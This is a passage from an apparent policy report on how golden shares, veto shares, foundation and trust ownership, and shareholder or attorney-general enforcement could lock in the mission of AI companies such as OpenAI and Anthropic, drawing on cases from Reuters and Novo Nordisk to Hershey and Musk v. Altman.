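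The Thomson takeover is harder to count as a success. The trustees approved it even though it put Reuters under the control of one family, which the first principle seems to forbid. Ellemann-Jensen said they could have refused, but Reuters was running out of money, and another principle required it to keep a leading position in world news. In return, Thomson extended the principles to the whole combined business. Ellemann-Jensen later called it "a damned good question" when a young journalist in Beijing asked him how anyone could be sure the trustees wouldn't break the principle again.

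I think the trustees' decision was defensible, since independence is of little use to a news agency that can't pay its reporters. But it shows how much discretion a veto holder has when its instructions conflict. The purpose in Anthropic's charter, "the long-term benefit of humanity", could justify approving or refusing almost any merger.

The trustees have also approved Woodbridge, the Thomson family's investment company, for as long as the family controls it. Woodbridge and the family together hold 70.56% of Thomson Reuters, according to a securities filing. Nobody else can reach 30% unless Woodbridge or the family sells shares, so the trustees currently have no occasion to use their strongest power.

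For the 2018 sale of most of the group's financial data business to the investment firm Blackstone, the trustees agreed to two further changes to the principles, according to The Baron's *Trust Principles* (2018). The first principle, which once protected the whole group from passing to a single interest, now protects only Reuters.

The trustees still have one useful veto that doesn't depend on anyone's shareholding. Thomson Reuters can't sell Reuters to an outsider without their consent. They are also more independent of the company than most such bodies. A committee nominates them, and two of its members join after consultation with the European Court of Human Rights. Thomson Reuters has one representative on the committee. Trustees serve at most nine years.

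### Steward ownership

The steward ownership movement aims to keep control of a company with people who work in it or are committed to its purpose, and to stop them from selling that control for profit. One method gives an outside foundation a small veto share. *Golden Shares and Social Enterprise* (Thomas, 2023) describes an American version in which managers get all the votes, investors get all the economic rights, and an independent foundation gets the vetoes. Thomas sees this as a way for managers and investors to trust each other, since each side worries that the other will give up the profits or the purpose.

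Sharetribe, a Finnish company that makes software for online marketplaces, uses this model. Its founders had watched companies such as Etsy put shareholders' profits first as they took on venture capital, according to a case study by the Purpose Foundation, which holds Sharetribe's veto share. Sharetribe gives votes only to its A and B shares and profits only to its C and D shares, according to Resilience.

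In this model, the veto share has 1% of the votes. According to Impact Terms, a guide to investment terms, it can block a sale of the company or a change to its structure. House of Beautiful Business reports that the foundation that holds the share must vote against any change to the ownership structure. Investors can't persuade it to agree, and it can't sell its consent, but it also couldn't make an exception like the one the Reuters trustees made for Thomson.

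The foundation has some internal checks. Three people sit on its board, and an elected council represents the companies in which the foundation holds vetoes. The board needs the council's consent to change the principles of steward ownership, according to the Purpose Foundation.

Sharetribe's two founders still controlled the company. They kept a majority of the voting shares for years and were "effectively in a dictatorial position", as one of them wrote for Sharetribe. The veto prevented them from selling the company but gave nobody the power to dismiss them. They voluntarily gave up their majority in June 2025, when Sharetribe moved to one vote per person. Staff can apply for a voting share after two years, and 19 of the 21 employees were eligible at the start.

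An AI company would struggle to copy Sharetribe's whole model, because the cap on investors' returns puts off venture capitalists and an AI company, unlike Sharetribe, has to buy billions of dollars' worth of computing. But it could adopt the veto share without the cap, since the veto needn't limit what investors earn.

### Ben & Jerry's

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the merger agreement preserved an independent board and let Ben & Jerry's continue its social activism. The board's powers came from that contract with Unilever, its new owner.

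The arrangement broke down after about 20 years. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. It later sued Unilever, alleging that Unilever had censored its statements on Gaza and Donald Trump and had ousted a chief executive who supported its activism. Unilever denied censoring the statements and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

Unilever spun off its ice cream business as Magnum in 2025. That December, Anuradha Mittal lost her position as chair of Ben & Jerry's independent board. Magnum has since accused her of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). She is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation and says they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights.

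In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). He found that the merger agreement did not let the independent directors sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They can still challenge new rules on who may join the board and sue in their own right over $4.5 million in payments that Unilever allegedly missed.

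So the directors were supposed to protect the mission, but they had no right to bring most of the lawsuits they would have needed. Magnum now owns the company and controls much of the money. In July the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charity, said it might not be able to keep operating unless Magnum restored its funding. Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to providing the funding (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

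Ben Cohen, one of the two founders, told Wells-Spackman (*Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026) that the dispute was about whether the company "will continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with". Unilever might reasonably answer that it had bought an ice cream company and that the company's political stands were costing it money. An AI company's safety board would face the same difficulty, because the owner would mostly notice the board when it cost money. Such a board would need an explicit right to sue and funding the owner can't cut off. A veto in the charter would also help, since the company would then need the board's consent before it acted.

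### Governments as holders

Britain made golden shares popular in the 1980s, when it sold off state-owned companies but wanted to keep some say over who bought them. Its golden share in Jaguar was meant to stop anyone from owning more than 15% of the carmaker until the end of 1990, but the government waived the limit in 1989 and Ford bought the company. As with Reuters and Thomson, the golden share could block a sale only if its holder chose to use it.

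The European Union's top court later restricted these shares because they can deter investors from other member countries. In 2002 it upheld Belgium's special powers over two gas companies. The Belgian government could intervene only to protect the energy supply and within fixed time limits, and companies could challenge its decisions in court. In 2003 the court ruled against Britain's share in the airport operator BAA, which capped any one holding at 15% and required government consent to sell certain airports. Britain has since left the EU, so these limits no longer bind it.

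#### U.S. Steel

Golden shares are rare in the US. S&P Global quotes a former Justice Department official who said it was "not normal" for the government to get shares in companies it reviews. The government got a golden share in U.S. Steel in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company for nearly $15 billion.

Under the government's golden share, U.S. Steel needs consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, close factories, or move production or jobs abroad, according to Fortune (2025). The government can also appoint one independent director, according to the law firm Weil, but one director can't replace the chief executive.

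The most unusual feature of U.S. Steel's golden share is that it gives the veto to Donald J. Trump by name. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* quotes the charter clause, which requires his written consent while he is president. When he leaves office, the power passes to federal agencies, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*. In his November 2025 *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump told the company that he held the share and named a Commerce Department official to use its powers.

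In September 2025, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, reportedly after the administration threatened to use its golden-share veto.

#### China

Chinese state bodies have taken "special management shares" in units of some technology companies. These are stakes of about 1%, often with a board seat. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got the right to appoint one of its three directors. A state fund took a similar stake in a unit of Alibaba in 2023.

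These stakes are probably the closest examples of a golden share in a major AI developer, because ByteDance and Alibaba train large AI models. But the stakes seem to have been aimed at online media, and it isn't clear whether they give the state any formal say over the models.

### Golden shares in frontier AI companies

No government is known to hold a golden share in OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX's xAI division, Google DeepMind or Meta. The US proposals made public in 2026 were for much larger stakes. According to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, though Anthropic stayed out of the talks.

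OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reports that Altman suggested every leading US developer put the same percentage into a fund that could pay dividends to the public. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) cites a person familiar with the talks who called them very preliminary.

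The think tank R Street, which opposes government ownership of AI companies, calls a partial stake of this kind a golden share. The term is confusing because ordinary shares carry no veto. At OpenAI, a 5% stake would give the government a claim on profits and very little control. If the government also wanted shares with special votes for directors, OpenAI would generally need the Foundation's approval to create them.

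Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that would give a public fund half of every "systemically important" AI company (Wu 2026, *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*). The government would also get full voting rights and board seats, according to betterthanrandom in *Wind of change*. With half the votes, the government would be the largest voter at most companies, so the bill would be closer to nationalization than to a golden share.

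A government would more naturally want a veto over releasing dangerous models, but it may not need a share to get one. Washington had already delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 by the time the 5% talks became public. Owning shares could even make the government less careful because, as Axios points out, it would have a financial interest in its own decisions about whether to limit a release.

### How a veto can become control

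The holder of a veto can demand something in exchange for its consent, as the venture fund Northgate could when Larkspur was running out of money. Suppose the founder had tried to keep Northgate from taking over by giving a foundation a veto over any sale and any new class of shares. When cash ran short, the foundation could then make its own demands, such as the appointment of its preferred chief executive.

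The founder would have more reason to believe the foundation's threat than Northgate's, because the foundation has no money in Larkspur to lose. That is a disadvantage of a holder with no economic rights, but it also means nobody can win the foundation's consent just by raising the share price.

A veto can also protect whoever is already in charge. If Larkspur's founder has most of the votes, a ban on selling the company keeps out careful buyers as well as reckless ones. A veto holder that can approve exceptions, as the Reuters trustees can, also has some power to choose the next owner.

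The conditions the EU court accepted in the Belgian case would reduce these risks. An AI company's charter could require the veto holder to decide within, say, 30 days, give reasons tied to a short list of dangers, and defend them in court if challenged. It could also forbid the holder to accept money, jobs or unrelated concessions in return for consent. The veto should belong to an office or an independent body, because a named person may use it for their own benefit.

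### The four questions

| | Reuters Founders Share | Sharetribe's veto share | U.S. Steel's golden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can choose most directors? | Normally the shareholders; the trustees only in a takeover emergency | The holders of voting shares | Nippon Steel; the government appoints one |
| Who can replace the chief executive? | The board | The board | The board |
| Who can sell or license the core assets? | The company, but the trustees can block a sale of Reuters | The company, but the foundation can block a sale of the whole | The company, but Trump can block factory closures and moves abroad |
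| Who can change these rules? | The company, but the trustees can block changes to their share | The company, but the foundation can block changes to the ownership structure | The company, but Trump can block amendments that would get around his veto |

In normal times, none of these holders can answer the first two questions alone, so a veto share can limit what someone does after winning control of a company's board but can't stop them from capturing the company that way.

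A veto's limits also depend on how the charter defines the forbidden act. A veto over a sale would not have stopped Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection, because Microsoft did not buy the company. An AI company's veto would have to cover copying and licensing the weights as well as sales, with an exception for ordinary customers.

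## What foundation-owned and trust-owned companies show

A foundation or trust that holds most of a company's votes can replace the board, which the holder of a veto share cannot do. Some companies have been controlled this way for more than a century. They are the best evidence available on how OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust might work over decades, although they are mostly in very different businesses, such as beer, insulin and chocolate.

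### How two Danish foundations hold control

An enterprise foundation, also called an industrial foundation, is a foundation that owns a business. Thomsen and Kavadis's *Enterprise Foundations* lists Ikea, Rolex and India's Tata Group as examples, but the structure is most common in northern Europe, particularly Denmark.

At Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, each A share carries ten times the votes of a B share. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns all the A shares and some of the B shares through its investment company, Novo Holdings, giving it 77.3% of the votes with 28.1% of the shares.

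The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Articles of Association* forbid it from selling the A shares. It can give up its majority only if the company needs this to stay competitive, for example in a merger or a large share issue. Doing so requires approval from two-thirds of the Foundation's board and the consent of a Danish regulator.

To raise money, the company could sell new B shares to outsiders, and the Foundation would keep its majority until those shares made up 63% of the enlarged company.

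Ten people run the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Employees of the group elect three, and the other seven choose their own successors by a two-thirds vote. The Foundation's *FAQ* says that four of the seven are currently independent. All seven face re-election by their colleagues every year and must leave at 75.

The Foundation can't rewrite Novo Nordisk's rules alone. An amendment needs two-thirds of both the votes cast and the share capital at the meeting, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*. If every share is represented, the Foundation has enough votes but is almost 39 percentage points short on capital, so the holders of more than half the remaining shares must agree. Ordinary shareholders at Meta and SpaceX have no check like this on the founder.

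At the brewer Carlsberg, a foundation created in 1876 holds about 30% of the shares and roughly three-quarters of the votes. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters, which has no stake in the brewery, elects the foundation's five directors, all of them academics. The directors therefore can't simply appoint their friends to the board, as members of a self-perpetuating board can.

Until 2007, the Carlsberg Foundation had to own at least 51% of Carlsberg's shares. The foundation then changed this rule to require only a quarter of the shares and a majority of the votes, and Carlsberg raised about 30 billion kroner (roughly $6 billion) to help buy part of a British brewer. The foundation gave up some of its economic rights to pay for growth but kept control.

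### Survival, turnover and profit

Economists had good reason to expect these companies to do badly, because a foundation's board members don't gain financially from the company's success and shareholders can't remove them.

*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned Danish firms with about 50,000 others between 2003 and 2012, excluding financial firms and very small ones. The foundation-owned firms were much larger, with an average of 817 employees against 38, so the study also compared them separately with large firms and with family firms.

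| | Foundation-owned firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of surviving beyond 40 years | 30% | 10% |
| Firms alive at age 30 that are gone by age 60 | 30% | 80% |
| Equity as a share of assets | 52% | 42% |
| Top managers leaving each year, per firm | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Score on an index of long-term behavior (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The difference in survival is large, but the difference on the index, which combines measures such as research spending, layoffs and debt, is very small. After adjusting for size and profit, the researchers found that foundation-owned firms were no less likely than family firms to close or be taken over in a given year. Some of the apparent effect of foundation ownership may therefore come from having any committed owner.

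Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned firms had about 0.07 fewer manager departures per firm each year than other firms, after adjusting for number of managers, firm size and performance. Without these adjustments, foundation-owned firms lose more managers because they have more of them.

Managers generally left foundation-owned firms less often than other firms, but this difference disappeared after a year in which the firm lost money. Departures then rose by about 0.09 more at foundation-owned firms than at others, enough to cancel the difference. Foundation-owned firms also lost more managers after a bad year than family firms did, perhaps because it is harder to fire a relative. The data don't distinguish between managers who quit and managers who were fired, but they don't suggest that foundations let failing managers stay.

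The study didn't measure whether foundation ownership makes companies more profitable. Earlier research on profits, growth and stock returns mostly found that foundation-owned companies did as well as others or slightly better. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review covering Scandinavia, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and the US, calls the model financially sustainable but says it requires a climate of good governance that "cannot be taken for granted".

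#### Distance between the boards

The most useful research for AI companies is on how close a foundation should be to its company. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Hansmann and Thomsen built a measure of the distance between the two and found that greater distance was associated with better economic performance. They studied 121 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008, according to the Tinbergen Institute's *ACLE Law & Economics Seminars Amsterdam* (2012).

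One argument is that a foundation's directors think like outside owners when they are kept at a distance from running the company. A director who helped plan a factory may defend it when it loses money, while one who sees only the results will ask why it is still open.

This is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, because a foundation may get more involved when its company is already in trouble. Still, it counts against OpenAI's argument for having mostly the same people on both boards.

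Danish foundations also have an interest in this research. Devex's *How Novo Nordisk's profits are reshaping global health funding* lists Steen Thomsen as Novo Nordisk Foundation Professor of Enterprise Foundations, and the Carlsberg Foundation has funded a research project on enterprise foundations. The findings come from official registers and company accounts, so this interest is no reason to dismiss them, but independent replication would be valuable.

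### The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaces the board

In 2025 Novo Nordisk was losing the US market for weight-loss drugs to Eli Lilly. Novo's board replaced the chief executive that summer. Hipwell and Parker (2025) report in *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change* that by October the company's shares had fallen 56% in a year.

The company's board then proposed to add a few directors and keep some of the old ones, but the Foundation wanted a much bigger change. On October 21, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors would not stand for re-election, and cited the Foundation's majority of the votes as a consideration. Shareholders elected the Foundation's candidates 24 days later.

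The new chair was Lars Rebien Sørensen, who also chairs the Foundation and was the company's chief executive from 2000 to 2016. BioSpace's *Novo Foundation replaces pharma's board, revealing deep divisions over leadership* quotes an analyst who called it "a bit of a coup". Sørensen rejected the word but said the Foundation did not want to govern the company this way in future.

Novo Nordisk's other shareholders could do very little, even though they own 72% of the company. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder, abstained from the board vote without giving a reason, according to The Financial Express' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025).

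The appointment went against the Foundation's own rules. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Novo Group Governance Principles* call for an arm's-length relationship with its companies and are meant to prevent any individual from having undue influence. One principle requires the company's chair to be independent. The Foundation's *Temporary Exceptions* suspended that requirement for two to three years because the need for an experienced chair "currently outweighs" the need for distance. Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen reported that the head of the Danish Shareholders' Association wanted an independent chair within 18 months.

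The Foundation may well have been right about the old board. Sørensen complained that it had reacted too slowly to the US market, and the results partly support him. But the principles were meant to restrain the same people who decided to set them aside. A rule that keeps two boards apart is weak if the more powerful board can suspend it, so any exception should require an outsider's consent.

Sørensen doesn't control Novo Nordisk on his own. He has one of the ten votes on the Foundation's board, plus a casting vote in a tie, and the board can choose another chair each year. He also gave up his seat at Novo Holdings to avoid chairing all three levels of the group. Only two of the five directors elected by shareholders were independent just after the change, but five of eight were after the annual meeting in March 2026, according to Novo Nordisk.

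It is too early to say whether the intervention worked. The finance chief will leave at the end of 2026 after 27 years at the company. *Otte udskiftninger på to år* (Jeppesen and Vestergaard, 2026) counts him as the eighth member of the top management team to leave or announce his departure since spring 2025.

The episode shows that a foundation board of part-time directors can act quickly to use a power it had mostly left alone. But the board acted because the company was earning too little, and the other shareholders also wanted higher earnings. A foundation that replaced a company's board for releasing a profitable but dangerous product would meet much more resistance.

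### Bosch

Bosch, the German engineering company, separates share ownership from voting power almost completely. The Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charity, owns about 94% of the shares but has no votes. Another body, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, has about 93% of the votes and practically no economic stake. The founder's family holds most of the remaining shares and votes. This division dates from 1964.

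The charity spends the dividends it receives from Bosch on causes such as health and education, but it can't demand larger dividends or sell the company. The people who vote can't profit personally from a sale, so neither they nor the charity has both a reason to sell Bosch and the power to do it.

Industrietreuhand's membership is the weak point, because its partners choose their own successors and include current and former Bosch managers as well as outsiders. Franz Fehrenbach, for example, was Bosch's chief executive until 2012, then led Industrietreuhand and chaired Bosch's supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses top managers. If the partners protected poor managers, the charity would lose income and could do nothing about it.

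German law supplies another check by having employees elect half of the supervisory board, although the chair, who comes from the owners' side, can break a tie. Draheim and Franke (2017) found in *Foundation owned firms* that German foundation-owned firms employ more labor than comparable firms. But foundation ownership doesn't guarantee anyone's job. Bosch announced 13,000 job cuts in September 2025, mostly at its car-parts business.

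### Patagonia

Patagonia, an American outdoor clothing company, adopted a similar division in September 2022. Its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family put all the voting stock, 2% of the company, into the Patagonia Purpose Trust. They gave the other 98%, which has no votes, to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that campaigns on the environment. The company was worth about $3 billion at the time.

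The trust elects Patagonia's board and must approve any change to the company's stated purpose. Profits that the company doesn't reinvest go to Holdfast, and Patagonia expected these to be about $100 million a year.

Patagonia's trust has more power over the company than Anthropic's trust has over Anthropic, because it holds every vote and no group of founders and employees can override it. But the Chouinards and their close advisers guide the trust, so it has not yet shown that it can disagree with the founder. The hard test will come after the family has gone, and the trust's first four years are weak evidence of how it will act then.

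### The New York Times

One family has controlled The New York Times Company since Adolph Ochs bought the newspaper in 1896. A family trust holds most of the company's Class B stock, which makes up less than 1% of all shares. Class B holders elect about 70% of the directors, and holders of the publicly traded Class A stock elect the rest.

The trust's beneficiaries are members of the Ochs-Sulzberger family, but its main objective is the editorial independence of The New York Times. Its terms direct the trustees to vote against any deal that would transfer control, unless they decide the deal would serve that objective better.

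In 2007, after a Morgan Stanley fund campaigned against the company's two classes of stock, holders of about 42% of the Class A votes withheld support from directors. The family kept the structure, and the fund sold its shares.

The company then ran short of money in the financial crisis, and in January 2009 it borrowed $250 million from the Mexican billionaire Carlos Slim at 14% interest. Slim also received the right to buy Class A shares, which later made him one of the largest shareholders, but he could not choose most of the board. The company repaid the loan early, in 2011. Borrowing at this high rate kept the family in control, and it was possible because $250 million was enough to meet the company's needs.

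The Sulzberger family's trust protects The New York Times from outsiders but not from the family itself. A.G. Sulzberger is both publisher and chair of the board, so readers depend on the family continuing to believe in independent journalism.

### The Hershey Trust

Milton Hershey, the American chocolate maker, gave his company to a trust in 1918 to support a school for poor children. By 2002 the trust had about 31% of the shares and 77% of the votes, almost the same as the Novo Nordisk Foundation has today.

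In July 2002, the public learned that the trust wanted to sell Hershey. More than half of the trust's money was in the company, and trustees normally have a duty to spread their risks. Hershey's share price jumped about 25%, and the chewing gum company Wrigley offered $12.5 billion.

The town of Hershey, Pennsylvania, depended on the company, and residents protested. The state's attorney general, who was running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale, and a judge temporarily blocked it in September. The trust's board then voted 10–7 to reject the offers.

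It isn't clear who was right. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated in a 2008 study that stopping the sale cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion. Part of that would have gone to the school the trust existed to support. The officials were protecting the town and its jobs, neither of which was part of the trust's stated purpose.

The Hershey trust may have been following its instructions, which is a problem for anyone designing a mission lock. Its job was to educate children, and the chocolate company was a means of paying for that. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's first stated object, by contrast, is to provide a stable basis for its companies' business and research. A charity that controls an AI company could argue, as Hershey's trustees did, that the money from selling the company would do more good than keeping it, unless the charity's purpose covers how the company behaves.

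The trust also had trouble governing itself. In 2006 it paid about $12 million for a local golf course, reportedly two to three times the appraised value. The attorney general's office investigated and obtained reforms in 2013 and more in 2016, including limits on how long board members could serve. A self-perpetuating board with billions of dollars and no owners can stray far from its purpose before any outsider has both the information and the authority to object.

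### The four questions

The board can dismiss the chief executive at all five companies. The other three answers vary more:

| | Who can choose most directors? | Who can sell the core assets? | Who can change these rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | The Foundation | The board, which the Foundation can replace | The Foundation, with enough other shareholders |
| Bosch | Industrietreuhand chooses half, including the chair, who can break ties | Management and the supervisory board, with Industrietreuhand for a full sale | Industrietreuhand |
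| Patagonia | The purpose trust | The board and the trust | The board and the trust |
| New York Times | The family trust | The board and the trust, which must normally oppose a sale | Mainly the board and the trust |
| Hershey | The school's trust | The board and the trust, though public officials may intervene | The board and the trust |

In each case one body has most of the power, so control of the company depends on who controls that body. Carlsberg has the best protection against a founder or manager taking control of it, because an outside academy chooses the foundation's board.

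### How far the evidence carries over

Companies that failed early can't become foundation-owned, which distorts the survival figures. Suppose 1,000 companies start in the same year and 300 are alive 30 years later. Thirty of the founders then give their companies to foundations. All 30 of those companies have survived for three decades, compared with 28% of the other 970, but foundation ownership can't have caused the difference because it began only after the 30 years.

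Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that foundation-owned firms still have much better survival after age 30. That comparison is fairer, but it doesn't rule out that founders choose a foundation because their company is already stable. The sample also starts with firms that foundations owned in 2003, so it omits foundation-owned firms that had closed or been sold by then.

Famous examples are even less representative, because people write admiringly about the arrangements that lasted. The Bancroft family held about 64% of the votes in Dow Jones, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, largely through trusts. In 2007 Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation offered $5 billion for the company, far above the market price, and enough of the family agreed to sell. Someone studying newspaper trusts today could easily include the *Times* but miss the *Journal*, because the Bancroft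 trusts no longer control it.

Most of these companies were also profitable before a foundation or trust took over, and they could pay for much of their own growth. Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership doesn't suit every company, because the company needs enough equity and cash flow to finance much of its own expansion. Carlsberg's $6 billion share issue was very large for a foundation-owned company, but OpenAI has committed to spend about 40 times as much on Microsoft's cloud services alone.

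Issuing enough new stock would end the Novo Nordisk Foundation's voting majority, but it wouldn't dilute the rights attached to OpenAI's Class N or Anthropic's Class T stock. However, both AI companies depend far more on investors than Novo Nordisk does, and those investors can press for changes to those rights.

The research also doesn't measure safety. A company can survive for a century, keep its managers and borrow little while harming people outside it, and no study here tested whether foundations give up profit to prevent such harm. There is good evidence that a foundation can keep a company stable and independent, but much less that it will make the company careful.

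### What the lasting arrangements share

Four features recur in the cases that have held so far:

- The holder can't easily sell its votes. Novo Nordisk's foundation may not sell its A shares, and the *Times* trustees must normally oppose a sale. Hershey's trustees and the Bancrofts had much more freedom to accept a good offer.
- The holder's purpose covers the company or its work, as well as the good causes that its profits support.
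- Someone outside has a role. A Danish regulator supervises foundations, an academy chooses Carlsberg's, and employees elect half of Bosch's supervisory board. The *Times* and Patagonia have less of this and rely more on the founding family.
- The company usually earns enough to refuse investors who want control. When the *Times* couldn't, it needed a fairly small loan and found a lender who would accept high interest instead of votes.

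Foundations and trusts that control companies are separate from management less often than research recommends. Former chief executives have led the controlling bodies at Bosch and Novo Nordisk, and the Sulzbergers run the newspaper that their trust protects. These companies have lasted anyway. At a drug company, such closeness mostly puts profits at risk, but at an AI company it could stop the foundation or trust from acting when the company endangers everyone else.

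## Who can enforce the mission: duties, courts and attorneys general

A foundation or trust can have enough power to restrain an AI company and still not use it. Someone else might then ask a court to step in, but courts only hear claims from people with standing, the legal right to bring them. For most promises about an AI company's mission, very few people have standing. Members of the public may have the most to lose from a dangerous model, but they usually can't sue until it has injured them.

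At an ordinary corporation, shareholders can't sue on the public's behalf either. James McRitchie, a shareholder activist, sued Meta's directors, arguing that most of its shareholders own stock in many companies and so lose money when Meta harms the wider economy. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate cases, dismissed the claim. It held that directors owe duties to shareholders only as investors in that company.

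### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit against a stated purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. This duty doesn't give those people a right to sue. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors don't owe someone a duty just because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders who own enough stock can enforce the balance.

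#### How much stock a plaintiff needs

The plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. Practical Law's *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (2020) explains that shareholders can combine their holdings to reach the threshold.

Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 (Anthropic, 2026), so a plaintiff needed 24,097 of them. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), which lowered the number to 20,583, or about one share in every 875,000.

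OpenAI isn't listed, so its shareholders need the full 2%:

| | Anthropic, after its first day of trading | OpenAI, at its valuation in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | $1.75 trillion | $852 billion |
| Value of 2% | $35 billion | $17 billion |
| Stake needed to sue | $2 million | $17 billion |

The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft can each meet the $17 billion threshold to sue. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, probably can too, but he is an unlikely plaintiff. He revealed at trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). If OpenAI goes public, the threshold will fall to $2 million, which would be one of the few clear gains for accountability from a listing.

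Many Anthropic employees presumably own enough stock to sue. Anthropic's trust doesn't, because its only share has no economic value. If the directors neglect the mission, the trust has to replace them instead of suing.

#### What the plaintiff has to prove

Suppose an Anthropic researcher with $3 million of stock thinks the board approved a model's release without considering the mission at all. She would probably have to sue on the company's behalf, which involves several steps:

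1. She must have owned stock when the board made the decision.
2. She must first ask the board to bring the case itself, or show that at least half of the directors couldn't consider her request impartially.
3. She must then show that the directors were uninformed or had a conflict of interest, or that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" what they did.

The third step is very hard. A board that read a safety report, discussed it for an hour and released the model anyway would almost certainly pass. The directors' shares in the company don't by themselves count as a conflict of interest, even though delaying the release would cost them money.

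Even if she won, the directors would probably pay no damages. Corporate charters commonly excuse directors from damages for carelessness, though they can't excuse disloyalty or bad faith. Under the Delaware Code, a failure to balance isn't disloyalty or bad faith unless the director had a conflict or the charter provides otherwise. She might still get an order stopping the release if the court acted before the model was out.

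Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013, but its courts have decided very few cases about the balancing duty, and no well-known ruling has found that a board breached it. The duty is more useful as a defense. If shareholders sued Anthropic for holding back a profitable model, its directors could answer that the law required them to consider more than profit. In explaining why it added the trust, Anthropic similarly says that this corporate form permits directors to weigh the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public.

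#### Failing to watch for danger

Shareholders may have a better claim under an older duty, which requires directors of every Delaware corporation to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's most serious risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it.

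A claim like this doesn't depend on the balancing duty, so the 2% threshold shouldn't apply. Because it concerns loyalty, the charter can't excuse the directors from paying damages. Even a founder with most of the votes can face such a claim. In July 2025, just after the trial began, Zuckerberg and other current and former Meta directors and officers settled a case over the company's handling of users' privacy for a reported $190 million.

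An AI developer whose board never asked about dangerous capabilities would be quite exposed to this claim. But OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety committees, and courts rarely hold directors liable when a monitoring system exists but works badly. The claim also depends on loss to the company, so it would be weak if a reckless release proved profitable.

### Charities

A charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous or loosely defined to bring a lawsuit, as when a charity is meant to benefit all of humanity. State attorneys general therefore enforce a charity's purpose for the public. They can investigate, demand documents and ask a court to recover misused money or remove directors.

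Donors usually cannot sue because a completed gift no longer belongs to them. In the 1980s, the Carl J. Herzog Foundation paid for scholarships in medical fields at the University of Bridgeport, which later closed its nursing department. The foundation alleged that the university had moved the money into its general funds. Connecticut's highest court ruled in 1997 that the foundation had no standing because it had kept no right to enforce the terms of its gift.

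This rule protects charities from lawsuits by every disappointed donor, but it leaves much of the enforcement to one elected official, who may be short of staff, busy with other matters, or running for higher office. A charity's own directors can often sue too. In 2023, California's Supreme Court ruled that a director who sues and then loses her seat can continue the case. OpenAI's charity is a Delaware corporation, so the California rule might not apply to it. If it did, and Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano sued, the other directors couldn't end the case just by voting him off the board.

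#### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk tried to get around the limits on donors by arguing that his $38 million was more than an ordinary gift. He said his dealings with Altman and Brockman had created a charitable trust, and that they had breached it by building a for-profit business. He also claimed that they had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped them. He asked the court to award up to $150 billion to OpenAI's charity and to unwind the for-profit structure.

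After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. They never reached the second question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft, on May 18, 2026.

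The time limit for the charitable trust claim was three years, and Musk sued on August 5, 2024. The two sides disagreed about when the clock had started:

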